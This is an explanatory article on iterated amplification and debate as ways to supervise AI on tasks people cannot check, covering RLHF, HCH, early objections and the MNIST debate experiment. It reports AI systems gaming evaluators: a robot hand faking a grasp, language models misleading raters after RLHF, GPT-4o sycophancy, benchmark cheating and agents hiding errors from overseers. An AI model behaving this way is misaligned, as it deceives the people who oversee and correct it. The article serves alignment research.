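# Iterated amplification and debate: from theory to experiments at OpenAI and back to theory

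## Training AI on work that people cannot check

Iterated amplification and debate are two proposals for training artificial intelligence (AI) systems on work that people cannot check directly. In iterated amplification, a model learns to imitate a person who has copies of that model as assistants, and the improved model becomes the assistant in the next round. In debate, two models argue against each other and a judge rewards the winner. Both proposals address the same problem. Models learn from examples or scores, and whoever supplies these will sometimes reward the wrong thing if they cannot tell good work from bad.

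Much of the early work came from a small group at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Paul Christiano led research there on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. He joined the foundation's board in September 2026. Daniel Filan, host of the interview podcast AXRP (2021), introduced him as a board member of Ought, a research non-profit that ran experiments with human participants. Geoffrey Irving was the first author of the 2018 paper that proposed debate, which he wrote with Christiano and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, a rival company. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes ran debate experiments with people. Christiano went on to found the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, and leading it is still his main job, according to Rob Wiblin's introduction to *One of AI's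 most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026).

### Where the training signal comes from

A model's training signal is the set of labels, scores or rewards it learns from. The overseer is the person, with or without AI help, who supplies that signal. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (Christiano and Amodei, 2018) notes that theory usually takes the signal as given, but in practice it has to come from somewhere.

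Training uses the signal in two main ways. In supervised learning, the model sees inputs paired with the right answers, such as photographs labelled with the names of the animals in them, and training adjusts the model until its answers match. In reinforcement learning, the model acts and receives a numerical reward instead of a right answer, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. A program can learn Go this way because the rules determine who has won.

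Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, the paper that reported the first tests of iterated amplification, sort tasks by the source of their signal. For some tasks an algorithm can compute the score or generate correct examples. For many more, a person can provide the signal, by doing the task or by judging an attempt at it. The authors call the remaining tasks "beyond human scale": a single person can neither perform them nor take in enough information to judge somebody else's performance. Setting economic policy is one of their cases, and managing the security of a large computer network is another. They give an example for each source under each kind of learning:

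| | An algorithm supplies the signal | A person supplies the signal | Beyond human scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Classifying images | Long-term prediction |
| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

In 2018 the authors knew of no general method for the right-hand column.

Two of them had described a milder version of the difficulty two years earlier. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discusses a robot that cleans offices. The best measure of its work might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can spend hours on every training example, so the robot has to learn from signs that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. The paper calls the search for ways around this problem "scalable oversight".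 A person with enough time could judge the office well, but no one person could judge a task beyond human scale, however long they spent on it.

### Learning from human feedback

Ordinary reinforcement learning may need thousands of hours of experience, far more than any person can sit and score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got round this by training a second model to predict what the person would say. A person watches two video clips of the learner's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The second model, now usually called a reward model, assigns a score to every moment of behaviour, and the researchers fit it to the choices people have made. If it gives clip A a total score of a and clip B a total score of b, its predicted probability that the person prefers A is

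e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Two clips with equal totals each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a clip that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Chess ratings use the same idea, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting the chance that one beats the other. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The learner then trains on the predicted reward, its new behaviour provides new clips for the person to compare, and the cycle repeats.

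People gave feedback on less than 1% of the learner's interactions with its environment, and each experiment with human raters took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons. When the researchers instead spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, the resulting backflip was less elegant.

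This made it possible to train AI on tasks where people can recognise success but can't demonstrate it. For example, people can see whether a simulated one-legged robot has done a somersault, even though they can't show it how. The method, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, later became a key part of how OpenAI made ChatGPT. But it works only when people can tell whether the AI has succeeded, and the 2017 experiments had already run into that limit. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to evaluators to be grasping it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth. They could fix the problem because they knew what a grasp was and could check whether one had happened.

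### Two designs for a transit system

Christiano and colleagues give comparing two designs for a city's public transit system as an example of a task with no such fix. One could train a model to imitate human verdicts on such designs, but those verdicts may be far from the best available. One could instead train it to predict how transit systems fare in the long run, but each new data point would take ten years to arrive. They write that a proper verdict would have to consider factors such as which groups of users each design serves badly, its capacity at the bottlenecks, the cost of disruption during construction, maintenance, interest on the debt, and how far the city should prefer savings now to savings later. The last of these is a value judgment that no measurement can settle.

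Suppose the city uses human feedback anyway. A planner reads pairs of designs written by a model and picks the better of each pair, a reward model learns from those picks, and the design model trains against the reward model. At first, the planner rejects designs that miss the hospital or cost twice the budget, and the model stops producing them. Eventually, the planner cannot see the remaining differences between designs, such as a ridership forecast that depends on one assumption in an appendix, or repairs that fall due in the fifteenth year. An honest forecast and an inflated one look equally careful, but the inflated one predicts more passengers. The planner picks it, and training makes inflated forecasts more likely, even if the model never set out to deceive anyone.

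The planner's honest mistakes do similar damage. If planners habitually underestimate the price of tunnels, a design that states the price correctly will lose to one that repeats the usual error. In their 2017 method, Christiano, Leike and their co-authors assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Random errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but a planner's mistake about tunnels goes in the same direction every time, so training on more comparisons reinforces it.

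Economists know the pattern as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. It is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Among designs by ordinary engineers, the ones planners like are probably better on average, so approval is a fair measure of quality. Training then searches for whatever earns the most approval and finds designs that ordinary engineers would never have drawn, including some that planners like for reasons unrelated to quality. The law describes a tendency, so experiments are needed to find how far a given measure can be optimized before it fails.

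The resulting behaviour is called reward hacking. The model finds a way to score well that defeats the purpose of the score, as with the design that moves its costs to where the planner will not look. Amodei and colleagues listed Goodhart's law as one source of reward hacking, along with software bugs and tampering with the sensor that computes the reward. They gave the example of a robot that is rewarded for using cleaning supplies, because more cleaning usually uses more of them, and that pours bleach down the drain. With language models, the term usually also covers pleasing the evaluator, and the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) defines it that way for training on preferences. The amplification paper noted that an agent that maximises reported user satisfaction may keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

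### How far approval and correctness come apart

In 2018 this was mostly an argument, with a few anecdotes such as the robot hand. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave better evidence. The team used human feedback methods to train small language models on two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing programs, for which the researchers had the right answers. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program. For the questions, the team used a reward model built from the general public's preferences between chatbots, which nobody had designed to be weak. Training against it raised human approval by 9.4 percentage points but barely changed correctness, and the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The models had learned to cherry-pick evidence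 from the passage or make it up. On the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read and still partly wrong, but that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to run.

The programming result deserves less weight because the reward counted only the two easiest tests, and a model trained on easy tests can be expected to fail hard ones. The evaluators were also rushed and would have caught more errors with more time, so the study measures what happens when people check work incompletely rather than when nobody could check it.

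A related failure occurred in a commercial product in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The model had done well on the company's standard tests and users in a small trial had liked it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later. The trial was a poor safeguard because, like the new reward, it largely measured whether users liked the model's responses.

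Developers have since reduced the cruder forms of reward hacking. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from late 2026 by the security startup Gray Swan, which tested models in 25 scenarios that offered a chance to cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a cheating rate of 0.8% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had a rate of 4.1%, while models from several other developers had double-digit rates. The best models' rates are low, but such a benchmark can count only the cheating that its designers know how to recognise. Models that developers penalise for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping, according to Wiblin's summary of lectures that Christiano gave in November 2026, and the planner would be unable to tell cleverer cheating from an improvement.

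### Three things a test might establish

If somebody proposed a better way to supply the training signal for the transit task, an experiment could show that the training loop runs, meaning that the parts work together, learning is stable, and the model ends up doing what the signal rewards. Researchers can test this without human participants. In some of the 2017 experiments, a program replaced the human rater and always chose the clip with the higher true score. The 2018 amplification experiments also used a hand-written algorithm in place of a person, and Christiano and colleagues wrote that the results gave no evidence about whether people can break real tasks into parts.

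Researchers can test these methods' assumptions about people without training a model. Learning from feedback assumes that a person can recognise good behaviour. Amplification assumes that a person can split a hard question into easier ones and combine the answers sensibly, and debate assumes that a judge can tell which side has the better case. To test amplification's assumption, for example, researchers could give planners separate findings on cost, ridership and risk for transit systems built decades ago, and check whether this brings the planners' overall verdicts closer to what happened. Such studies are slow, and a bad result may be due to poor instructions or the wrong participants as easily as a wrong assumption.

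The most important safety claim is that the method stays safe when the model is stronger than its overseer. Testing this requires a model that can find and exploit mistakes the overseer cannot see, and an independent way of knowing the truth. These requirements conflict, because if the experimenters know the right answer, people can check the work. Experimenters usually compromise by limiting the overseer while keeping the correct answers themselves, as Wen and colleagues did with their time limits. This is reasonable, but a hurried student checking a small model's code may fail in different ways from a careful expert checking the work of a model that knows far more.

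Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, the training loop ran as intended and approval went up, but this led evaluators to accept more wrong answers. When OpenAI began testing amplification and debate in 2018, researchers could build training loops on toy problems and recruit people for studies, but they had no model that could out-argue an attentive adult about a transit plan. That October, OpenAI acknowledged that working directly on tasks beyond human scale was too hard for a prototype.

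## Iterated amplification as a proposal, 2014 to 2017

By then Christiano had been writing about the problem for almost four years, mostly in blog posts, where he developed iterated amplification piece by piece.

### Approval, HCH and ALBA

In December 2014 Christiano proposed approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer, whom he called Hugh, would rate each action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Most people who worried about powerful AI instead pictured a system that would choose whatever actions it expected to achieve its goal. Christiano thought an approval-directed agent would fail more gently. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a motive to conceal the error, since Hugh would correct it. If Hugh rates actions lazily, an approval-directed agent just does mediocre work, and Hugh can notice this and take more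 care.

Christiano acknowledged at the time that such an agent can still find actions that Hugh rates highly by mistake, as happened with the planner and the transit model. Hugh's judgment also limits what the agent can do, because it acts only on what looks good to both of them. Christiano suggested starting with a simple agent and a simple overseer and strengthening them in parallel.

In January 2016 Christiano described the extreme case of a strengthened overseer. Suppose Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine too. Consulting it amounts to consulting another Hugh, who can consult further Hughs, without limit. Christiano called this HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". If each Hugh asks four questions and the consulting stops after three levels, 85 people (1 + 4 + 16 + 64) contribute to one answer. With ten levels, the number is about 1.4 million.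 Nobody can build the unlimited version, but Christiano thought it was the best precise definition anyone had of a person's "enlightened judgment". A developer could approximate it by letting a person consult a model and training the model to predict the person's answers. He did not know whether such an approximation would be as capable as the technology behind it, and guessed that one based purely on prediction would not be.

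ALBA, from the same year, was a scheme for training a reinforcement learner along these lines. A person working with copies of the current agent would supply the reward that trains the next agent. The scheme needed a way to make the overseer more capable than the agent, a way for the overseer to see why the agent acted as it did, and a "red team" to look for situations where the agent would misbehave. Christiano wrote code for the scheme, *alba*, in which he described the system as theoretical and admitted to "a number of deal-breaking problems". He ran the code with stand-ins for the AI to force himself to be exact about every step, which could expose a missing step but couldn't show that any of the steps would work.

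In October 2016, Christiano described capability amplification, the separate problem of making the overseer stronger. It calls for a procedure that turns any policy (a rule for turning inputs into outputs) into a better one, rather than a direct definition of good behaviour. In his example, a question-answering system cannot answer whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, but a person with twenty seconds can work it out by asking the system simpler questions. The person asks how to measure solubility, then how much of each substance dissolves in a litre of water. The system answers 360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar, and the person concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble.

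Christiano also suggested that researchers look for obstructions, which he defined as boundaries between weaker and stronger policies that amplification cannot cross, however often it is repeated. In a toy case, Hugh's brain computes an arbitrary function of a string of bits, which he hears at one bit per second, and the only way to learn the function's value is to ask him. If the whole procedure lasts N seconds, no team of Hughs can find the value for a string longer than N bits. In a more realistic case, copies of a person who has never encountered calculus write a textbook on general relativity, each working for a single day. If none of them can learn the subject in a day, the understanding has to be spread across the team, which Christiano wrote sounded like a hard problem.

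### The procedure

Christiano and colleagues gave the method its standard notation in 2018. H is the person and X is the model.

1. H receives a question Q and writes a subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. X answers the subquestion. H reads the answer and writes another subquestion, up to a fixed number.
3. H writes a final answer A. H and the copies of X, working together like this, make up the combined system Amplify^H(X).
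4. Training adjusts X so that it gives the answer A when it sees Q on its own. This is distillation, in which one fast model learns to reproduce the answers of a slower combined system.
5. The improved X takes the place of the old one, and the process repeats.

In one line, with X₀ as the untrained model:

Xₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify^H(Xₙ))

Suppose H is the city's planner and has to choose between two transit designs. At first X answers at random, so H works alone and can answer only small questions, such as how many people a river tunnel can carry per hour with 12 trains of 800 places each (9,600) and how many are forecast to cross the river in the busiest hour (11,000). X then learns to answer questions like these.

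In the first round of amplification, H gets a harder question, which is whether design A can cope with the morning peak. H asks X for the tunnel's capacity and the expected demand, and answers that the design will be 1,400 places short. H answers questions about design B, costs and construction in the same way. X learns to give all these answers without subquestions. In the second round, H takes up the original choice and asks X whether each design copes with the peak, what each will cost over thirty years and which districts each neglects. H weighs the answers and picks design B, and X learns to give that verdict too.

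In the second round, H never looks at the number of trains, because X has already learned to do that work. The full tree of questions behind the verdict is therefore implicit, and nobody works through all of it. The ridership assumption in an appendix, which the unaided planner missed, can now get its own careful check if someone higher in the tree thinks to ask about it.

X loses a little ability each time it imitates the combined system imperfectly. In *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), which includes Christiano's comments on a draft, Chi Nguyen writes that a round is worthwhile only if amplification raises ability more than distillation lowers it. Christiano added that the rounds would happen continuously while the model trained, not as separate projects.

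### The analogy with AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, just after the AI company DeepMind published its Go program AlphaGo Zero, Christiano pointed out that the program already worked in much this way. As he explained in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), it learns to predict good moves and who will win. It uses both predictions to guide 1,600 steps of search through possible continuations, plays the move that the search favours, and trains its move predictor to predict that choice directly. Better predictions make the next search stronger, which gives the predictor a better example to learn from. The predictor corresponds to X and the search to amplification. A later version, AlphaZero, also mastered chess and shogi. Other researchers had independently published the same general method as "expert iteration" and tested it on the board game Hex.

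The large difference is that amplification has no external reward. Somebody wins every game of Go, even one between two terrible players, and the result keeps the program's predictions tied to what works. In amplification, what counts as a good answer depends entirely on how H chooses subquestions and combines the replies, so if H and X drift into error together, nothing outside the loop corrects them. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and doubt about amplification's stability partly motivated the algorithmic experiments of 2018.

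Alex Mennen (2018) noted another limit in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*. People measure a Go program's success on a single scale, often without distinguishing its capability from its alignment. AlphaGo Zero is therefore good evidence that this kind of loop can raise ability, but hardly any evidence that it preserves good intentions.

Still, Christiano had changed his mind about what researchers could usefully do. In October 2016 he had called capability amplification less tractable than his other research problems and a poor choice for machine learning researchers. A year later he thought they could already study amplification that preserves alignment, using existing machine learning or groups of people.

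### What has to be true

The proposal assumes that breaking questions up helps. If H with several copies of X does no better than one copy alone, X has nothing to learn from them. The most ambitious version of this assumption is that some experts are above a threshold of general ability, meaning that with enough time, memory and similarly able assistants, they could eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could.

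Distillation must also pass on H's good intentions, not just H's answers. Small imitation errors could add up over a hundred rounds. Alex Zhu's *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, calls it a common misconception that he meant to rely on imitation alone. Imitation would get each new model started, but reinforcement learning would be the main means of keeping it aligned, and the amplified system would help set the rewards. The later proposal thus kept the approval-directed agent of 2014, but its overseer was now a person with a team of AI assistants. Christiano relied on corrigibility to counter accumulating errors. A corrigible model is, roughly, one that helps people stay in control of it and correct it. He expected a somewhat corrigible model to want to become more so, and Zhu reports that he would have been far more pessimistic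 about the whole agenda without this intuition.

Christiano used the term "informed oversight" for the problem of ensuring that the overseer can tell what the model is doing. For example, someone who rewards a model for original art needs to be able to recognise plagiarism. Being more intelligent than the model may not be enough, because training can give the model knowledge that its overseer never acquired. The plan was to train the model to explain its actions in as much detail as the overseer wanted, to audit a random sample thoroughly, and to penalise deception heavily. If the audits cover one action in a hundred and never miss anything, the model can no longer expect to gain from cheating once the penalty exceeds 99 times the gain. But no penalty is large enough if the auditor cannot recognise the deception. Zhu wrote that nobody yet knew how to get such explanations from a model, and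 that Christiano was spending more effort on this than on any other part of the agenda.

The result also has to compete with unsafe methods. Christiano (2017), in slides from that January, set the aim of producing aligned versions of "whatever AI systems actually work". Otherwise developers have an incentive to skimp on alignment, and unaligned systems gain influence. The combined system is needed only for training, so the extra cost falls there, and the finished X should cost about as much to run as any other model. An overseer ten times as expensive as the model is affordable only if it rates fewer than one action in ten.

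In 2017 Christiano gave this basic strategy a chance of "perhaps as high as 50%" of eventually working for the best reinforcement learning agents. If the four assumptions were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 84% to give that figure.

### Early objections

Jessica Taylor, who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment, liked that Christiano was attacking the whole problem. But in *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda* (2017), Taylor argued that parts of ALBA were hard to analyze formally. Proving that HCH gives good answers would require a mathematical model of a reasoner with limited time and memory for which HCH works, and then a demonstration that people fit that model. Neither existed. That left arguments that each part was plausible. Taylor found such arguments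 hard to act on because they rarely come with a model strong enough to prove anything.

Christiano replied that researchers might be able to use broader concepts, such as how much optimization a system performs, instead of modelling limited reasoners. He wanted an argument from plausible empirical assumptions, each supported by very good evidence, and did not expect a formal proof. On that view, theory alone could never complete the case for amplification, and experiments were part of the plan well before OpenAI ran any.

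Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, doubted that a system made of good parts would itself be good. In a critique that MIRI published in May 2018 with Christiano's replies, he drew on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, where a person who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese by following written rules, and the person's own wishes have no effect on the output. Yudkowsky feared the same would be true of a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" of people who each work for one day and never see the overall picture. He asked how copies of someone who starts the day knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening would ever invent Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks that depends on calculus. They might do it by mechanically carrying out the steps of a cleverer program, but then their good intentions would not affect what that program did. This resembles Christiano's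 own example of the relativity textbook.

Christiano answered that he had never assumed that aligned parts make an aligned whole. He thought trouble came from optimization towards the wrong ends, and he hoped to combine the parts without introducing any. He agreed that well-meaning copies could together carry out harmful optimization. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far thinking can be broken into pieces, and he proposed to settle this by finding simple tasks on which they expected different results. Inventing an optimization technique was well beyond the machine learning of 2018, so that task could not yet be used as a test.

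Yudkowsky also attacked distillation, arguing that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be trustworthy but harder to build than a system that outperforms the person. For example, it is harder to build a Go program that scholars can't distinguish from the nineteenth-century master Shusaku than one that beats him. A looser imitation might do the task but also do something else, like a program that solves a Rubik's Cube while secretly using the computer's memory to transmit phone signals. Christiano conceded that he could not rely on perfect imitation. He was counting on informed oversight and methods for finding rare but severe failures, and wrote that proof that either was impossible would leave him "largely convinced that I'm doomed". This exchange was the more damaging one because he had no working method for either. Yudkowsky nevertheless urged funders to give Christiano as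 much money as he could use.

In 2018 the cryptographer Wei Dai raised a more concrete difficulty with translation. A machine translator learns countless regularities from pairs of sentences, and a person who does not know the language cannot recover them by asking subquestions. Dai's objection applied even if H was an expert translator, because Christiano had considered showing each copy of H only a very small piece of the input to protect it from manipulative messages. An expert who sees a few words at a time can't use their feel for the language. Dai could see only one way to match the machine, which was for the copies of H to act as its neurons, each doing a sum without knowing what it was for.

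Christiano suggested that H could ask whether a phrase was likely to be an idiom, or which rule of grammar could have produced it. Dai replied that this replaces translation, which models learn well from examples, with explicit linguistics, which models might find harder. And if linguists were collectively wrong about something, every copy of H would repeat the mistake, while a model trained on sentence pairs could learn the correct pattern from the data. These problems cast doubt on whether amplification could compete with unsafe methods, because a developer who trained directly on the sentence pairs could end up with the better translator. Christiano later developed them into a more general argument.

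## Debate and its first experiment, May 2018

Amplification works only if H thinks of the right subquestion. If the planner never asks about the ridership assumption in the appendix, the inflated forecast goes undetected. Debate assigns a second model to search for weak points and rewards it for finding them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) wrote in *AI safety via debate* that they came across the idea while trying to better understand amplification.

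Irving described how he arrived at debate in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). He had imagined training one model to explain answers to people, then another to explain the explanations, in a chain with no end that he could see. AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, suggested a solution. If each new explainer looks for flaws in the previous explanation, the chain becomes a two-player game, and machine learning was already very good at those.

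### The game

1. Two models see the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The answers may be identical.
3. The models take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A person reads the debate and decides which model said the most useful true things.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, which makes the game zero-sum.

The two debaters can be copies of one model, which learns by playing against itself, as AlphaGo Zero did. People do not have to judge every debate, because a reward model can learn to predict their verdicts.

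In the paper's example, someone asks where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind. If Alice had used her second turn to switch to Hawaii, she should have lost, because Bali had already beaten Alaska. This rule encourages a model to open with its best answer.

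Debate is a training method. After training, a developer can ask the model a question and use its opening answer without running the rest of the debate. The hope is that a model trained against an opponent that exposes bad answers will learn to give good ones. Users can still run a full debate if they want more confidence, but one transcript doesn't prove much because, as Beth Barnes told Filan, a win is evidence for the winner's answer only if the loser raised all the relevant criticisms.

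This depends on the paper's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim is true, two well-trained debaters should both end up telling the truth as convincingly as they can.

### What a limited judge can decide

The authors supported this hope with an analogy from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, it may be hard to find a route through 500 towns that is shorter than a given distance, but anyone with a proposed route can add up its length. Every problem in P is also in NP. Whether NP contains anything harder was still an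 open question in December 2026, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a board game with a limit on the number of moves. A computer can go through the possible games one at a time, reusing the same memory, though there may be too many to finish in practice.

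In the table, H is a program that replaces the human judge, runs in polynomial time and answers yes or no. The question is q, ∃x means "there is an x such that" and ∀y means "for every y".

| Statements before H decides | The answer is yes if | Class | Comparable training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P | Supervised learning |
| One | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| Two | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | Two-round game |
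| A polynomial number | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE | Game of variable length |

With no help, H can solve only problems in P. If a model may make one statement, it can give a solution for H to check, which extends H's reach to NP. Learning from human feedback also reaches NP. With two statements, Alice must make one that holds up against every reply Bob could give. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, H can decide every problem in PSPACE, provided both debaters play perfectly.

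A small case shows why. Let x, y and z each be 0 or 1, and suppose Alice claims that

∃x ∀y ∃z: (x = 1 or y = 1) and (y ≠ z)

Alice chooses x, Bob chooses y, and then Alice chooses z. She sets x to 1, which satisfies the first bracket, and sets z to the opposite of Bob's y. This works whatever Bob chooses, so the claim is true. The judge sees a single line of play, such as 1, 0, 1, and checks two conditions. This game has only eight possible lines, but one with 100 variables would have about 10³⁰, and the judge would still check just one. The general result follows because mathematicians already knew that every PSPACE problem can be translated into a formula of this kind.

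If Alice has to choose z before Bob chooses y, Bob can copy her value and break the second condition, so the claim is false and Bob should win. But if he picks the other value by mistake, Alice wins and the judge accepts a false claim. The theorem rules this out by giving the debaters unlimited computing power, an assumption that later caused serious problems for debate. It also assumes that the judge, though limited, never makes a mistake.

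The paper's example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and since her figures have to add up to seven, at least one is wrong. If she says four below 8 and three from 8 to 15, Bob picks the upper half, which contains only two. She then splits that half the same way, and after four rounds she is defending a claim about one number, such as that 8 is prime. The judge checks that number and Bob wins. Each extra round doubles the range a debate can cover, so about 332 rounds would be enough for all numbers of up to 100 digits, which nobody could count directly.

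Irving and colleagues took the analogy to mean that a weak judge need not limit a strong model, as long as training gets close enough to perfect play. They did not expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. Later work strengthened the theory by reducing how much the judge has to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) had one debater write out a whole calculation and the other point to a single faulty step. The result still assumes all-powerful debaters, but the judge has to read only 23 bits for a calculation of about a million logical steps.

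### Recognising digits from a few pixels

Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a real debate, so the team used pictures. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the blog post that accompanied the paper, explains that the experiment replaced debaters who can think better than the judge with debaters who can see more, and that each pixel they revealed stood in for a point in an argument.

The pictures came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that the researchers had trained to recognise a digit from either four or six randomly chosen non-black pixels. Both debaters saw the whole picture. One argued for the correct digit and the other, the liar, for a wrong one. They took turns revealing one pixel each until the judge had four or six, and the judge then decided which of the two claimed digits fitted better. In the main version,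 the liar had to name a digit at the start and stick to it. Another version was harder for the honest debater, because the liar won if the judge favoured any wrong digit.

| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar can change digit | Debate, liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The debate figures are the share of games that the honest debater won, averaged over who moved first. The judge had an easier choice, between two digits instead of ten, but the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the picture as a loss if any lie succeeded. Commitment made a large difference because it let the honest debater choose pixels to refute one particular lie. Without it, an honest debater who moved first with four pixels won only 51.0% of the time, barely better than the judge did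 with random pixels.

OpenAI suggested that a picture of a 5 contains more pixels that make it look like a 5 than that make it look like something else. The lies that worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. OpenAI attributed this to the rule that debaters could reveal only non-black pixels. The easiest way to show that a digit is not an 8 is to point to a black spot where an 8 would have a white stroke, and the rule prevented this.

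The experiment tested whether the honest debater wins when both sides play well and the judge sees very little, and in this game it usually did. It did not test training, because neither debater learned anything. Both chose their moves with a search program that simulated 10,000 continuations per move and could consult the judge. The debaters also had fixed roles, whereas under the proposal each model would choose its own answer, and the hope is that it would choose the truth.

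Leaving out language mattered even more, because debaters could mislead only by choosing which real pixels to reveal. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a DeepMind research agenda published that November, called the results promising but raised the question of whether lying is still harder when statements are not easy to check. OpenAI also put a version for human players online, using photographs of cats and dogs. One early player, whose account Shah (2018) summarised in *The Alignment Newsletter #6*, became more optimistic about debate but worried that it worked only because the examples were toy problems.

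### Debate and amplification

In amplification, H writes the subquestions and X answers them, whereas in debate one model picks the subquestion most likely to show that the other's answer is wrong, and the other has to respond.

Irving gave the Future of Life Institute the example of well-meaning people assessing a job applicant. The applicant's name is influencing them, but none of them thinks to ask whether it is. In amplification, that question could go unasked at every level of the tree, whereas a debater could raise it.

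Both methods still depend on the same implicit tree of questions and answers. Amplification trains a model on questions from all over the tree. A debate follows one path down it, and if the opponent is strong enough to find any false answer, finding no error on that path is evidence that the rest of the tree is sound. Christiano thought debate's main advantage was that a debater could head directly for a mistake deep in the tree that amplification's training might never reach.

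Complexity theory also suggested that the two methods were nearly equivalent. The class PSPACE can be described as the problems that games of polynomial length can settle, or as the problems that a computer can solve by breaking them into subproblems to a polynomial depth. Debate resembles the first description and amplification the second. The remaining differences looked adjustable, since developers could train amplification's questioner to expose flaws in the answerer's answers, or train debaters partly on statements written by people. Christiano and Irving both thought that the two methods would either both work or both fail.

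Debate can be more efficient than amplification. If a judge can compare any two vacation spots, a debate can find the best of 1,000 in two statements: Alice names a spot, and Bob names a better one if there is one. Amplification would need about ten levels of pairwise comparisons. But debate only works here if Bob can find the better spot. Irving gave the example of a debate over whether black swans exist when there is only one in the world. The false answer wins if the honest debater can't find that swan.

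### Doubts about truth and about judges

Irving and colleagues devoted a long section of their paper to reasons for worry, beginning with the judge. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. If Alice opens with a popular falsehood, Bob's best reply may rest on facts that both models accept but the judge does not. The theory implies that some standard of judging is good enough, but nobody knew whether people meet it. The authors suggested taking majority votes among several judges, testing judges to find the better ones, and training them.

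They also imagined a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob defends the lemma, and they narrow the dispute to one small inference that uses terms the judge doesn't know. In principle, the judge can still check its logical form. The authors expected this to leave readers uneasy, and wrote that only experiments could show whether people can do it.

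Some true answers are also hard to defend one point at a time. A conclusion may rest on ten pieces of evidence, none convincing alone. The paper proposed that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack only overconfident claims. Wei Dai objected that an honest, well-calibrated debater will be somewhat overconfident about half the time, and an opponent can pick out the worst case. He also expected short debates to favour answers with short defences. For example, if two models debate which program is better, showing that one runs faster is easier than showing that its design is sound.

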